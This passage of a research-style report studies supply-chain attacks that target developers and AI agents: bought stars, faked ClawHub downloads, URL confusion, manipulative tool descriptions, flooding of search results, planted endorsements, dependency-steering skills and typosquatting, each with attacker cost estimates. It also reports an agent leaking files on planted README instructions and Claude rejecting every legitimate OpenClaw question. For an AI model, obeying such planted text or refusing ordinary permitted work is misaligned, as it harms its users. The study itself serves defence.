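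This was surprising given earlier research. Shen and Sood cite an experiment with an artificial music market in which showing download counts made leading songs even more successful. In another, on a news site, early upvotes led other users to upvote too, except on posts about information technology. Shen and Sood suggest that developers have a stronger reason to look past popularity, because a bad package can break their program. Developers can also check the documentation and see how quickly the maintainers respond to problems.

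But the results don't show that developers saw the inflated numbers and ignored them, because hardly anyone may have looked at such obscure packages. The extra stars would also have been easy to overlook, since the untreated projects already averaged 53 stars, though the median was 0. And the boost was brief, whereas a commercial campaign can keep adding stars for months.

Rare adoptions are also hard to detect. The median reflects a typical package, so it hardly moves if a large company adopts one package out of 25. The average would reflect that adoption, but it is extremely noisy because a few packages have enormous download counts. In the second experiment, Shen and Sood could reliably detect an increase in the average only if it was at least 83%.

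A small trial could miss an effect large enough to make buying stars profitable. Suppose that buying 50 stars for a malicious package, at $5, leads a company to install it in one case out of 80. Stars for 80 packages would cost $400, slightly less than $439, the average price of access to one victim in 2026. Yet a trial with 25 packages would have a 73% chance of producing no such installation, and one installation wouldn't noticeably change the median.

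### Borrowing another project's stars

A malicious package can also display another project's stars. When publishing a package, its author can list the address of the project that supposedly contains its source code. If a rating service doesn't check that the package really comes from that project, the package gets credit for it. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2026) calls this URL confusion.

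They studied its effect on SourceRank, a score that the website Libraries.io gives packages by adding up 18 measures. Five of these measures, including the numbers of stars and contributors, depend at least partly on the linked project. Researchers have used SourceRank to check packages recommended by ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

SourceRank counts stars on a logarithmic scale, so 100 stars add 2 points and 10,000 add 4. At the lowest price for stars, the first 2 points would cost about $10 and the next 2 another $990. Linking to a project that already has stars is free. One malicious package in the study, frexco-pip-requests, linked to the project of the package requests, which has more than 50,000 stars and 600 contributors. Under the scoring rules, those stars are worth log₁₀(50,000) ≈ 4.7 points and the contributors log₁₀(600) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.4. The link can also help earn up to 3 points for having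 a source project, an introductory document and basic information. The total could reach about 9 points, while the median harmless package in the study scored 7.

Removing fake stars does not prevent this, because the borrowed stars are real. Montaruli and colleagues suggest checking whether the linked project contains the same files as the package and whether the two publish new versions at about the same time.

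Montaruli and colleagues tested how well SourceRank separates malicious packages from harmless ones, using 48,666 packages uploaded to PyPI over 80 days in late 2024, of which 210 were malicious. The harmless packages scored 7.75 on average and the malicious ones 3.46, so the score partly separates the two groups. But the 15 malicious packages that used URL confusion averaged 10, higher than the harmless packages.

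Montaruli and colleagues then treated every package below a cut-off score as malicious. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged packages that are malicious with the share of malicious packages that are flagged. Even with the best cut-off, F1 was only 14.87%. This is partly because only about one package in 230 was malicious, so even a modest false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than correct detections.

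On an older collection of known malware and harmless packages, SourceRank's F1 was 94.5%. SourceRank deducts 5 points once Libraries.io marks a package as removed from its registry, and all the malicious packages in the older collection had been marked this way. In the newer collection, Libraries.io had marked only 6 of the 210 as removed five months later. The score therefore worked well mainly for packages that nobody could install any more.

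URL confusion is still uncommon. Montaruli and colleagues found it in 4.2% of malicious packages in the older collection and 7.0% in the newer one, and they describe it as a growing threat. The higher figure is based on just 15 packages, four of which came from a single campaign, so the increase could be due to chance.

### What attackers got for their money

The best evidence of a return comes from malware on GitHub pages rather than from packages. Around January 2024, the malware network that He and colleagues later used to test StarScout infected more than 1,300 victims in less than four days, according to IBM's *3,000 “ghost accounts” on GitHub spreading malware*. If the login data from each computer sold for $10, the data was worth about $13,000, enough to buy 130,000 stars at the lowest price. But there was no comparison group of similar pages without fake stars, so we can't tell how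 many victims would have run the malware anyway.

In May 2026, a malicious copy of an OpenAI release called Privacy Filter reached the trending list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Its page showed more than 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), though some of those may have been automated. The page also imitated OpenAI's name and copied the original description almost word for word. Either could have fooled people without the download count, so this case doesn't show whether the count influenced them.

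Besides persuading visitors, which raises q in the profit formula, popularity can attract more of them, which raises N. Shen and Sood tested mainly persuasion, because they kept the number of stars too low for a project to trend. Visibility is harder to buy than stars. Only 78 of StarScout's 18,617 projects appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending lists, though the archive covered just five programming languages. Attackers can try to rise in GitHub's search results by other means. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes projects that publish trivial updates automatically or fill their descriptions with popular keywords.

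There is no good evidence that small purchases of stars or small boosts to download counts led people to install packages. But at these prices, even a slight effect could be profitable. In the earlier example with 20,000 install decisions, raising the chance of being picked from 1% to 1.1% was worth $100, enough to buy 1,000 stars. That 10% increase in installs is far too small for Shen and Sood to have reliably detected in the average.

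## What moves an agent's choice

Inflated stars and downloads had no detectable effect on developers in Shen and Sood's experiments. We can infer little about agents from this result, because they rely on different evidence and often choose from a list that a search program has already ranked.

### From a search to a choice

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a skill for managing email. The agent writes a search query and sends it to a registry. The registry ranks its skills against the query and returns a short list. The language model reads the text that comes with each entry and picks a skill, which the harness downloads.

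*ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes a common way of ranking tools. An embedding model converts the query and each tool's name and description into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search returns the few tools whose numbers are closest to the query's, and the language model receives only those.

The agent also sees little of the short-listed tools. For an MCP tool, the model gets the server and tool names, a description and a list of the inputs the tool accepts, according to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026). It doesn't get the code. *Skill Roulette* (2026) points out that the agent chooses a skill from its name and description before reading the rest of the instructions.

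The chance q that an agent picks the attacker's skill is therefore a product:

q = chance of reaching the short list × chance of being picked from it

If a persuasive description reaches the short list only 1% of the time, and the model picks it 90% of the time when it does, q is 0.9%. A dull description that reaches the short list 50% of the time and is then picked 20% of the time has a q of 10%. *MetaCascade* (2026), a study of malicious skills, counts an attack as successful only if the same skill reaches the short list and is then picked.

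The order in which tools are listed also affects which one an agent chooses. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 two identical tools, and the model used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found a gap of about 72 percentage points in two newer, smaller OpenAI models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two equivalent tools only 21% of the time.

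A fake download count can help an attacker even if the model never sees it. If the registry ranks by downloads, the count can put a skill on the short list and move it to the top. If the registry also displays the count, it may directly influence the model's choice.

### Fake downloads on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open source AI assistant that runs on the user's computer and can read email, manage a calendar and run commands. It was first called Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot. Users add skills from ClawHub, where anyone can publish them.

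In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a ClawHub skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, it displayed a harmless message telling users that O'Reilly had hacked them. He used a script to raise its download count to over 4,000. He told The Stack that ClawHub didn't limit the rate of requests or check for repeated downloads by the same person. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment.

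*Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a larger demonstration, which the company reported to ClawHub on 16 March 2026. By then ClawHub ignored repeat downloads from the same user or address within an hour. But anyone could call a function that raised the download counter without these checks. Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and meetings, then requested more than 20,000 downloads of it. Within minutes the skill ranked first in its category.

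The skill sent Silverfort the user's name and the computer's network name whenever it ran. Over six days, Silverfort recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities, including some at public companies. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report.

However, one agent can run the same skill many times, so there may be fewer machines than executions. The total works out at 650 executions a day, which would come from only 65 machines if each agent ran the skill ten times a day. At $10 a machine, an attacker would earn $650 from 65 machines, compared with $39,000 from 3,900 machines.

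Silverfort also did not publish an identical skill without the fake downloads for comparison, and some people would probably have found an Outlook skill anyway. The demonstration can't separate the effect of being first from the effect of a large number beside the name. It also can't distinguish installs that people chose from those that agents chose.

In a single test, Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the malicious one, explaining that it had the highest score. ClawHub calculated that score partly from how well the skill's text matched the query and partly from its downloads, so the fake downloads reached the model through the relevance score.

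This is a plausible way to fool an agent, but it was tested only once, and a model's explanation of its choice may not give the actual cause. The agent might have chosen the skill from its description alone. Silverfort also uses the demonstration to promote its own security plugin for OpenClaw. O'Reilly didn't test an agent's choice. Together, the two demonstrations show that an attacker could fake ClawHub's counts almost for free and that people then ran the skills. They don't measure how many of those people, or their agents, chose the skills because of the counts.

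### Malicious projects that assistants recommended

Attackers have also reached agents through projects with hardly any stars. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects. More than 800 of them were disguised as skills or MCP servers, with names suggesting they connected agents to Gmail, WhatsApp or business software such as Databricks. Their READMEs contained instructions to download and run a file, which installed a program that steals passwords and login sessions.

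Island, which sells a web browser for companies, counted more than 14 million downloads of files from about 200 of the projects. This isn't the number of victims, since some downloads may have been automated and some people may never have opened the file.

The researchers then asked popular assistants for software without mentioning any of these projects. When they asked Google's Gemini for a free Walmart MCP server, its first recommendation was a FakeGit project that had five stars. ChatGPT listed the same project among three options and called it the best place to start.

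Claude Code did somewhat better when Island asked it for a free skill for writing cinematic prompts. It searched the web, opened a harmless project and a malicious one, and recommended the harmless one. But it also offered the malicious project as an alternative and repeated that project's instructions, including one to click past a security warning. In other runs, Claude Code looked at the files more closely and refused to recommend the malicious one.

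Island doesn't report how many runs it made, so its examples can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The requests were also narrow. The agents may have had few free Walmart servers to choose from, and they might have preferred a rival with 5,000 stars to the fake. Still, the tests show that an agent can recommend a project without many stars, real or bought. The fake's name matched the request, and its README read like ordinary documentation.

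### What a description can do

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how much a tool's description matters. Faghih and colleagues took 258 requests from a standard test of tool use and offered the model two copies of the tool each request needed. They added a sentence to one copy's description and ran each request twice, swapping the order of the tools. Any remaining difference in use had to come from the added sentence.

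One copy of the tool had an added sentence that called it the most effective for its purpose and urged the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used that copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the plain copy in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The ratio was about 4.3 to 1 when the added text said that the tool was actively maintained, and about 12 to 1 when several such additions were combined. None of the additions changed what the tool did.

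GPT-4.1 is an old model, and an instruction to use a tool whenever possible is crude. Wang tested ordinary sales language on GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. The praise contained no numbers or claims about capabilities, and neutral filler kept the tool descriptions about the same length. With four kinds of praise combined, nano chose the praised tool 96% of the time, up from 53%, and mini chose it 90% of the time, up from 47%.

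A single superlative, such as calling a weather tool "world-class", raised the share by 31 points with nano and 39 with mini. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of the weather forecast, raised it by 28 points with nano and 40 with mini. The checkable fact therefore had no clear advantage over the superlative.

Praise never led either model to pick a tool that covered the wrong country or language. But when the tool's flaw was a numerical limit too low for the task, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51%. For example, when a request needed a tool that could handle a 300 MB file, nano picked one with a 5 MB limit in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with praise.

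In three other subject areas that Wang had held out, the combined praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, although no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect there. Wang also ran looser experiments on five models, all of which preferred a sales-heavy description to a neutral one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the sales-heavy description about 68% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 chose it about 95% of the time. Warning the models that some tools came from commercial partners reduced the effect only in Claude.

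Li and colleagues found that non-promotional details can matter even more. They offered five models tools that differed in only one respect and estimated how much each difference changed the odds of a tool being picked. A typical change to the list of inputs raised or lowered the odds by a factor of about 46, and a typical change to the server's name by a factor of about 4. When an email tool competed with an otherwise identical one, renaming its input from "to" to "recipient_id" cut its share of picks to between 1% and 10%, while renaming the input "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%.

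The models probably avoided the tool because "recipient_id" suggests that it needs an account number rather than an email address. When a request included someone to copy in and only one tool supported this, all five models picked that tool. An attacker can't easily persuade a model to choose a tool that plainly doesn't fit the task, but can gain a lot when several tools would work.

Filtering out boasts wouldn't remove this advantage. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote skill descriptions and reusable prompts that shared task-related phrases but never told the model which skill to choose. Across eight models, the share of requests that went to the intended skill rose from 15.2% to 63.5%. Human reviewers blocked 2.9% of these texts, compared with 91.4% of texts that openly steered the model. The attack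 works only if the user has already installed the skill and then reuses a prompt the attacker wrote, so it wouldn't get a new skill onto a machine.

### Endorsements planted on the web

An agent that searches the whole web also reads claims about a product on other pages. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether fabricated pages could make an agent recommend the attacker's choice. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with fabricated ones. With six variants of the attack, each model faced 264 attempts.

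Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. Text hidden in a page's code, where people wouldn't see it, rarely worked on any model. Apparent agreement between pages worked much better. When three pages that looked like an institution, a news site and a forum all recommended the same thing, Gemini 3 Flash recommended it too in 73% of cases.

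In a separate test on that model, adding more fake pages made the attack more successful when the pages looked independent. One such page succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Repeating a single institutional page made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the fake pages among the results. FakeGit may have benefited from a similar effect. Island found more than 600 listings of FakeGit projects on public registries of skills and MCP servers, and some reproduced the attackers' READMEs, so one attacker's text could look like several sources to an agent.

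Chen and colleagues also invented skills and planted three pages recommending each one. They tried this in 18 cases across three skill systems, for jobs such as booking travel and running payroll. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill in 17 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none.

Claude got a perfect score, but it also failed to give a useful answer to any of ten questions about OpenClaw skills that involved no fake pages. In eight of them, it rejected OpenClaw or its skills altogether. An agent this suspicious is hard to exploit, but its owner may well switch to another agent.

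GPT-5.4-mini's results are harder to explain, because it had resisted nearly every attack on the ordinary questions. It searched very little, so Chen and colleagues suggested that it relied on its training data. That would help with health or finance but not with skill systems newer than the data. If so, a model's good record on familiar subjects is poor evidence that it will choose new software safely.

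All these figures apply only after the attacker has got the fake pages into the search results. For a popular query, this could be the most expensive part of the attack, and the study didn't estimate its cost.

### Crowding out the alternatives

An attacker who can publish many tools doesn't need any one of them to be persuasive. Jawad and Brunel's ToolFlood attack fills the agent's whole short list with the attacker's tools, so any tool the agent picks belongs to the attacker.

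The attacker first uses a language model to write many tool names and descriptions, each relevant to several likely requests. They then select the smallest set they can find that would fill the short list for as many of those requests as possible. They don't need to know which embedding model the registry uses, since a different one estimates well enough which texts are close in meaning.

On a large public collection of tools, ToolFlood succeeded for up to 95% of requests when the attacker's tools made up about 1% of the total. In a registry of 10,000 tools, that would be about 100 entries. Jawad and Brunel note that open registries typically require only a free GitHub account or a cheap web domain, and that they don't limit the number of entries or review them in advance.

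A search that takes popularity into account should be harder to flood with new tools, because they start with no downloads. Even an unreliable download count helps if faking downloads in bulk costs something, but on ClawHub in early 2026 it cost almost nothing.

### Skills that steer later choices

Attackers can also use an installed skill to influence what the agent installs afterwards. Coding agents often load a skill's instructions at the start of every relevant task, and many honest skills recommend particular packages. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied malicious skills that use this to promote an attacker's package, an attack they call Dependency Steering.

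One study gave five small open models ordinary Python tasks and counted how often their code or install commands included a package called awesome_request. In the simplest version, a skill told the model to prefer that package. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, included it in 87.5% of tasks in one set, while Llama-3.1-8B included it in 7%.

Liu and colleagues then had another model rewrite the added instructions repeatedly, keeping the approaches that worked best. On the same tasks, this raised the rate to 100% for the Qwen model and 79% for Llama. On tasks taken from real programming questions, the rates for the five models ranged from 21% to 72%.

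These figures are upper limits, because the instructions were rewritten only to succeed, without having to stay inconspicuous. The experiments also stopped at the generated code, so a harness or a user might still have blocked the package. None of the models was as capable as those in the leading commercial agents.

Still, a skill stays in place from one task to the next. If it succeeds in 21% of tasks and tasks are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten tasks is 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 91%. The skill can consist entirely of advice, so a scanner looking for malicious code would find nothing in it. The malicious code arrives later, in a package the agent seems to have chosen on its own.

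### Counts against wording

Some of the sentences Faghih and colleagues added were claims about popularity, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows how often agents used the edited tool divided by how often they used its unedited copy.

| Sentence added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 GitHub stars | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Over 100,000 GitHub stars | 1.16 | 0.99 |
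| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Most effective, use whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Several additions combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

Claiming a hundred times as many stars made no difference to either model. GPT-4.1 apparently responded a little to the mention of stars but not to the number. When OpenAI's o4-mini had to choose between a tool that claimed 100,000 users and one with the sentence about effectiveness, it used the second in 87.3% of cases and never used the first.

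Wang's results also support this, though less strongly. Calling a tool popular among developers raised its share by 18 points with nano and 16 with mini, about half as much as a superlative did.

But these were sentences in a tool's description, and the tool's author could have made them up. A model might give more weight to a count that comes from the registry. No published experiment seems to have changed only the star or download count of a package or skill in a registry and measured which one agents chose. Such an experiment would also have to vary the list order separately, since items with higher counts often appear higher in the list.

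The closest test used songs. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents based on 13 models choose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. Some agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and others didn't. The researchers measured the effect with the formula

D = Σ p(i) × log[p(i) ÷ p₀(i)]

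Here p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations when the counts were visible, and p₀(i) is its share when they were hidden. D is zero if showing the counts doesn't change any song's share, and it grows as the two sets of shares become more different.

The counts changed the choices of all 13 models, even when the songs were in random order. On average, D was about nine times as high as in an earlier experiment with people, and about four times as high when the most recommended songs also came first. In that order, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal without counts did, for every model. An attacker might therefore gain more from faking approval early than from adding it steadily over time.

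This is good evidence that a number supplied by the system can sway a model, but it may overstate the effect on software. There is no right answer when choosing between lyrics, so an agent has little else to weigh against the crowd's opinion, whereas a skill either supports Outlook or doesn't. The comparison with people is also rough, because those in the earlier experiment listened to songs instead of reading lyrics, and the songs were different. More capable models followed the counts less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the most popular songs came first.

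Models can also follow a rating that contradicts the text beside it. *PrivacySkills* (2026) tested labels that ranked skills by how well they protected privacy. When it reversed the labels, agents generally shifted towards the skill that opened confidential records, although the descriptions still made clear what each skill did. At least one model largely resisted the reversed labels.

A boast in the description sways an agent's choice far more than a popularity claim there does. Whether it also outweighs the registry's own download count is still unknown. On a registry that ranks by downloads, the count could matter more than any wording because it determines which descriptions the model reads.

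### From buying stars to testing text

An attacker who buys GitHub stars can't find out in advance whether they will work. They pay, wait for delivery and watch the installs, and GitHub may delete the stars in the meantime. But the attacker can test text on the victims' model before publishing it.

At Churilov's 0.54 cents per query, an attacker could test 20 versions of a description 50 times each for $5.40, about the price of 50 cheap stars. With 50 trials, the standard error of a rate near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an effect like the 43 points that Wang measured. Testing complete agents would cost more, but the attacker could test only the best two or three versions that way.

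The possible gain is also larger. In the earlier example, there are 20,000 install decisions, half of all installs are blocked, and each machine is worth $10. If the attacker's skill starts with a 1% chance of being picked and GPT-4.1's ratios apply to the odds in this larger market, a sentence claiming 1,000 stars would be worth about $180 and the sentence about effectiveness about $6,000. Neither costs anything to write. The real gain would probably be smaller, since those ratios come from a choice between two identical tools.

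The most effective claims may not look like advertising. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), a study of attacks on skill registries, tested sentences stating that a skill received daily updates or that security engineers had made it safe. A false claim of this kind is as easy to write as a true one, so by Spence's reasoning these claims shouldn't work as signals for long, and they will work only while models accept them as true.

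Honest publishers can write the same kind of praise. In Wang's model, every publisher gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but once they all add it, their shares are equal again. An attacker would then need praise just to keep up. Wang suggests that registries could end the contest by hiding sales text from agents, listing capabilities in fixed fields and shuffling the order of results. In the experiments, fixed fields without sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88% when the praised tool's numerical limit was too small. Someone would have to check what publishers enter in those fields, which is part of the appeal of catalogues that list only reviewed skills.

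Fake accounts are still useful to attackers now that text is easy to generate. The FakeGit campaign used about 6,600 GitHub profiles to publish 7,600 projects, nearly one profile per project. Some profiles imitated real developers, with usernames that differed by a single character. An attacker who once needed hundreds of accounts to praise one project can now use them to publish hundreds of projects, each with its own apparent author and a README written for the searches an agent is likely to run.

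## Misspelled names and untrusted sources

Persuasive text helps an attacker when an agent is comparing packages. Typosquatting doesn't require persuasion, because the victim has already chosen a genuine package and then requests the wrong name from the registry.

Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, measured how well this worked on people. He uploaded about 200 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, with names similar to those of popular packages. His code was harmless but reported back to a university server whenever it ran. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, the code ran 45,334 times on 17,289 computers between early November 2015 and late January 2016. Bagmar and Saraf give the period as two weeks, but *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) describes two phases that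 lasted about two months in total.

That is more than 80 computers per package. If the login data from each computer had sold for $10, the 2025 price, Tschacher could have made about $173,000 from his bachelor's thesis experiment.

Some of the wrong names were not typos. For part of the experiment, Tschacher's program also searched each computer's command history for other names that had failed, such as scikit for scikit-learn, and he registered some of these for the second phase. About 10% of the internet addresses he could trace to a named host belonged to Amazon's cloud service, so some installs probably came from automated scripts that repeated somebody's mistake.

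Tschacher counted the mistakes but not the correct installs, so his results don't give an error rate for people.

An agent can copy a misspelled package name from a file, even if it doesn't make typing errors itself. Bagmar and Saraf found tdqm, a misspelling of the progress-bar package tqdm, in over 960 dependency lists on GitHub. The tdqm package is harmless, but if it weren't, one person's typing error in a project's dependency list could affect every agent that later set up that project.

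### Twelve altered projects

Bagmar and Saraf tested how agents handle such files by building small Python projects with working code and planting a problem in each. Their twelve scenarios fall into five classes: wrong names, untrusted sources, versions with known vulnerabilities, altered installer settings and misleading error messages.

They tested nine combinations of harness and model in June 2026. Claude Code ran three Claude models, Copilot ran two of those three, and Codex ran three OpenAI models. Cursor used its automatic setting, which picks a model for each request. Counting that setting as a model, the tests covered seven models in four harnesses. The agents received the ordinary setup request described earlier, with no security advice.

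Four of the name scenarios and the version scenario each used ten packages with three runs per package, for 30 runs per combination. The other scenarios had ten runs per combination.

A run counted as caught only if the agent avoided or reported the problem before installing anything. Bagmar and Saraf generally checked which packages were on the machine at the end instead of relying on the agent's account. In the four name scenarios, each run 30 times, nobody had registered the wrong names, so an attempt to install one counted as a failure. Agents failed 91 of these runs, and in 68 of those they warned the user only after issuing the install command, when a real attacker's code could already have run.

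Bagmar and Saraf also gave the agents a few unaltered projects. The agents installed the right packages and raised no false alarms, so they weren't treating every project as suspect.

The table adds up the results for all nine combinations. The untrusted registry has two rows because Bagmar and Saraf tried it at two kinds of address.

| Problem in the project | Runs in which agents caught it | Combinations that always caught it |
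|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 | 7 of 9 |
| Misspelling in the project's settings file | 270 of 270 | 9 of 9 |
| Plausible variant, usually a hyphen or dot out of place | 217 of 270 | 3 of 9 |
| Misspelling with an innocent-sounding explanation | 234 of 270 | 6 of 9 |
| README and settings file give different names | 90 of 90 | 9 of 9 |
| 377 misspellings in one dependency list | 44 of 90 | 3 of 9 |
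| Dependency confusion | 55 of 90 | 5 of 9 |
| Untrusted registry at a local address | 17 of 90 | 1 of 9 |
| Untrusted registry at a public address | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 |
| Untrusted registry hidden in the dependency list | 25 of 90 | 1 of 9 |
| Installer settings that add an untrusted registry | 30 of 90 | 2 of 9 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 of 9 |
| Error message that suggests an unrelated package | 90 of 90 | 9 of 9 |

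### Wrong names

Agents almost never fell for crude misspellings such as tranformers for transformers. They failed more often when the wrong name looked like one a programmer might have chosen, such as azurecore for azure-core. Cursor accounted for 28 of the 53 failures with these plausible variants. Each of the ten variants caused at least one combination to fail. Agents tried to install azurecore in 5 of 27 runs and a variant of ruamel.yaml in 12 of 27.

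An attacker would still have to register these names, and a registry can refuse a name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation.

Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models recognise misspellings because security warnings in their training data mention so many of them. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a model should be easier to fool with lookalikes of packages it has rarely read about.

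The good results may also be partly specific to Python. When Bagmar and Saraf tried the name requets in place of the npm package request, Opus 4.8 detected the misspelling, but Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 installed the package. Opus doesn't always detect misspellings either. It had a perfect score on names in the main tests, but in a separate session it installed tdqm when a user asked for it by that name.

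### The right name from the wrong place

An installer normally downloads packages from the public registry, but a project's files can add other registries. Companies use this to distribute private packages, and the AI toolkit PyTorch distributes some versions through its own registry. An attacker who adds a registry to a project's files can supply a malicious package under a correctly spelled name.

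Dependency confusion exploits installers that look in several registries and take the highest version number they find. Bagmar and Saraf cite the researcher Alex Birsan, who described in 2021 how he got his code into Apple, Microsoft and other companies by publishing public packages with the same names as their private ones. In their own test, Bagmar and Saraf instead faked a public package. The project needed a private package from an additional registry, which also offered a fake version 99 of the popular testing tool pytest. An installer looking for both packages would therefore take the fake pytest.

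All five combinations using Claude Code or Copilot avoided the fake in every run, while the Codex models and Cursor avoided it in at most two runs in ten. Some models avoided it without necessarily detecting it, because they installed the packages with separate commands. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to precautions against incompatible versions.

In the simpler untrusted-registry scenario, the agent read a README with instructions to install a package from a server that Bagmar and Saraf controlled. When the server had a local address, and so appeared to run on the user's own machine, only Opus in Claude Code consistently refused. But developers run local copies of registries, and Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that an agent can reasonably trust one.

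The public address is a fairer test. Opus in Claude Code and both Opus and Sonnet in Copilot refused to install the package in all ten runs. The other six combinations always installed it. Bagmar and Saraf's summary that agents miss source attacks "almost everywhere" is therefore too strong for this scenario and for dependency confusion, though it fits the local and hidden registries.

When Opus refused the local registry, it had downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that searched for passwords and keys. This code was in plain view, but real attackers hide theirs. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign called PromptMink, in which attackers moved their malicious code into compiled files, which language models can't easily read. Opus might do much worse against a package like that.

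The weakness extends beyond Python. Bagmar and Saraf repeated the registry test on npm and Cargo, the installer for the Rust language, with Opus and Sonnet in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Only Opus refused before installing, and only when an npm package came from a public address.

No agent refused to install an old version with a known vulnerability. Opus mentioned the vulnerability afterwards in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot. A vulnerable old version is less urgent than a malicious package because it contains a mistake rather than an attacker's code. An attacker earns nothing from the mistake without finding a way to reach and exploit the finished program.

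Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Singla and colleagues of 117,062 dependency changes. In that study, agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people.

Every combination rejected the package suggested by an error message. Bagmar and Saraf infer that agents are more sceptical of a program's output than of a project's own files. But the project already contained the supposedly missing component, so the suggested package was also unnecessary.

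### The same model in two harnesses

Bagmar and Saraf also ran the same model on identical projects in different harnesses. With the local registry, Opus 4.8 caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot. But with the public registry, Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot, where it caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 0 of 10 in Claude Code. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

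They attribute the first result to Claude Code's approval step, which they think gives the model a moment to act on its doubts, and the second to security advice in Copilot's built-in instructions. Neither explanation is established. All the runs were non-interactive, so nobody was there to approve commands. Changing the harness also changes the instructions, tools and permissions together, so the experiment shows that the harness affects the results but not which part of it is responsible.

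The harness also affected how often Sonnet caught wrong names. In the scenarios with plausible variants and innocent-sounding explanations, Sonnet caught 37 of 60 in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in Copilot. In Claude Code it tended to run the README's install command, while in Copilot it wrote a new dependency file first, which may have given it another chance to correct the name.

So a model's results in one product don't reliably predict its safety in another. Attackers have the same problem, because a trick that works on Sonnet in one harness may fail on Sonnet in another.

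### What an altered README is worth

Suppose an attacker has altered the README of a project that 1,000 agents will set up. Nothing else blocks the malicious code, and each machine is worth $10. If the nine combinations were equally common, their average failure rates would give the following income:

| Change to the README | Share of runs in which agents failed | Expected income |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | 0.7% | $74 |
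| Plausible variant of the name | 19.6% | $1,963 |
| Untrusted registry at a public address | 66.7% | $6,667 |

The combinations aren't equally common, and if all 1,000 users ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the expected income would be zero in every row. But for an attacker facing a mixture of agents, q is about 90 times as high for the untrusted registry as for the crude misspelling. npm and PyPI also don't scan packages on the attacker's own registry for malware and can't remove them, which could lower D and lengthen the exposure window.

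This comparison assumes the attacker already controls the README, and getting that control may be the hardest part. An ordinary typosquat in the public registry can reach anyone who gets the package name wrong, while an altered README reaches only the people and agents who set up that project. To reach them, the attacker has to attract users to a new project, pass off a copy as the original, or persuade the maintainers of a popular project to accept a change.

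Maintainers might well accept one. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, asked 15 people at a European university to review READMEs and improve their clarity. The READMEs contained planted instructions to send private files elsewhere, and none of the 15 identified these as suspicious. The researchers hadn't asked them to look for attacks, so an alert maintainer would probably do better. An agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model than those in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, sent the files in up to 85% of runs.

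Agents don't make ordinary typosquatting worthless either. If their better spelling had prevented 99% of Tschacher's installs, he would still have reached about 173 computers, worth $1,730 at $10 each. Uploading the packages was free, so criminals can keep publishing misspelled names for the people who still type them, even if hardly any agents install the packages.

### How closely the tests resemble ordinary use

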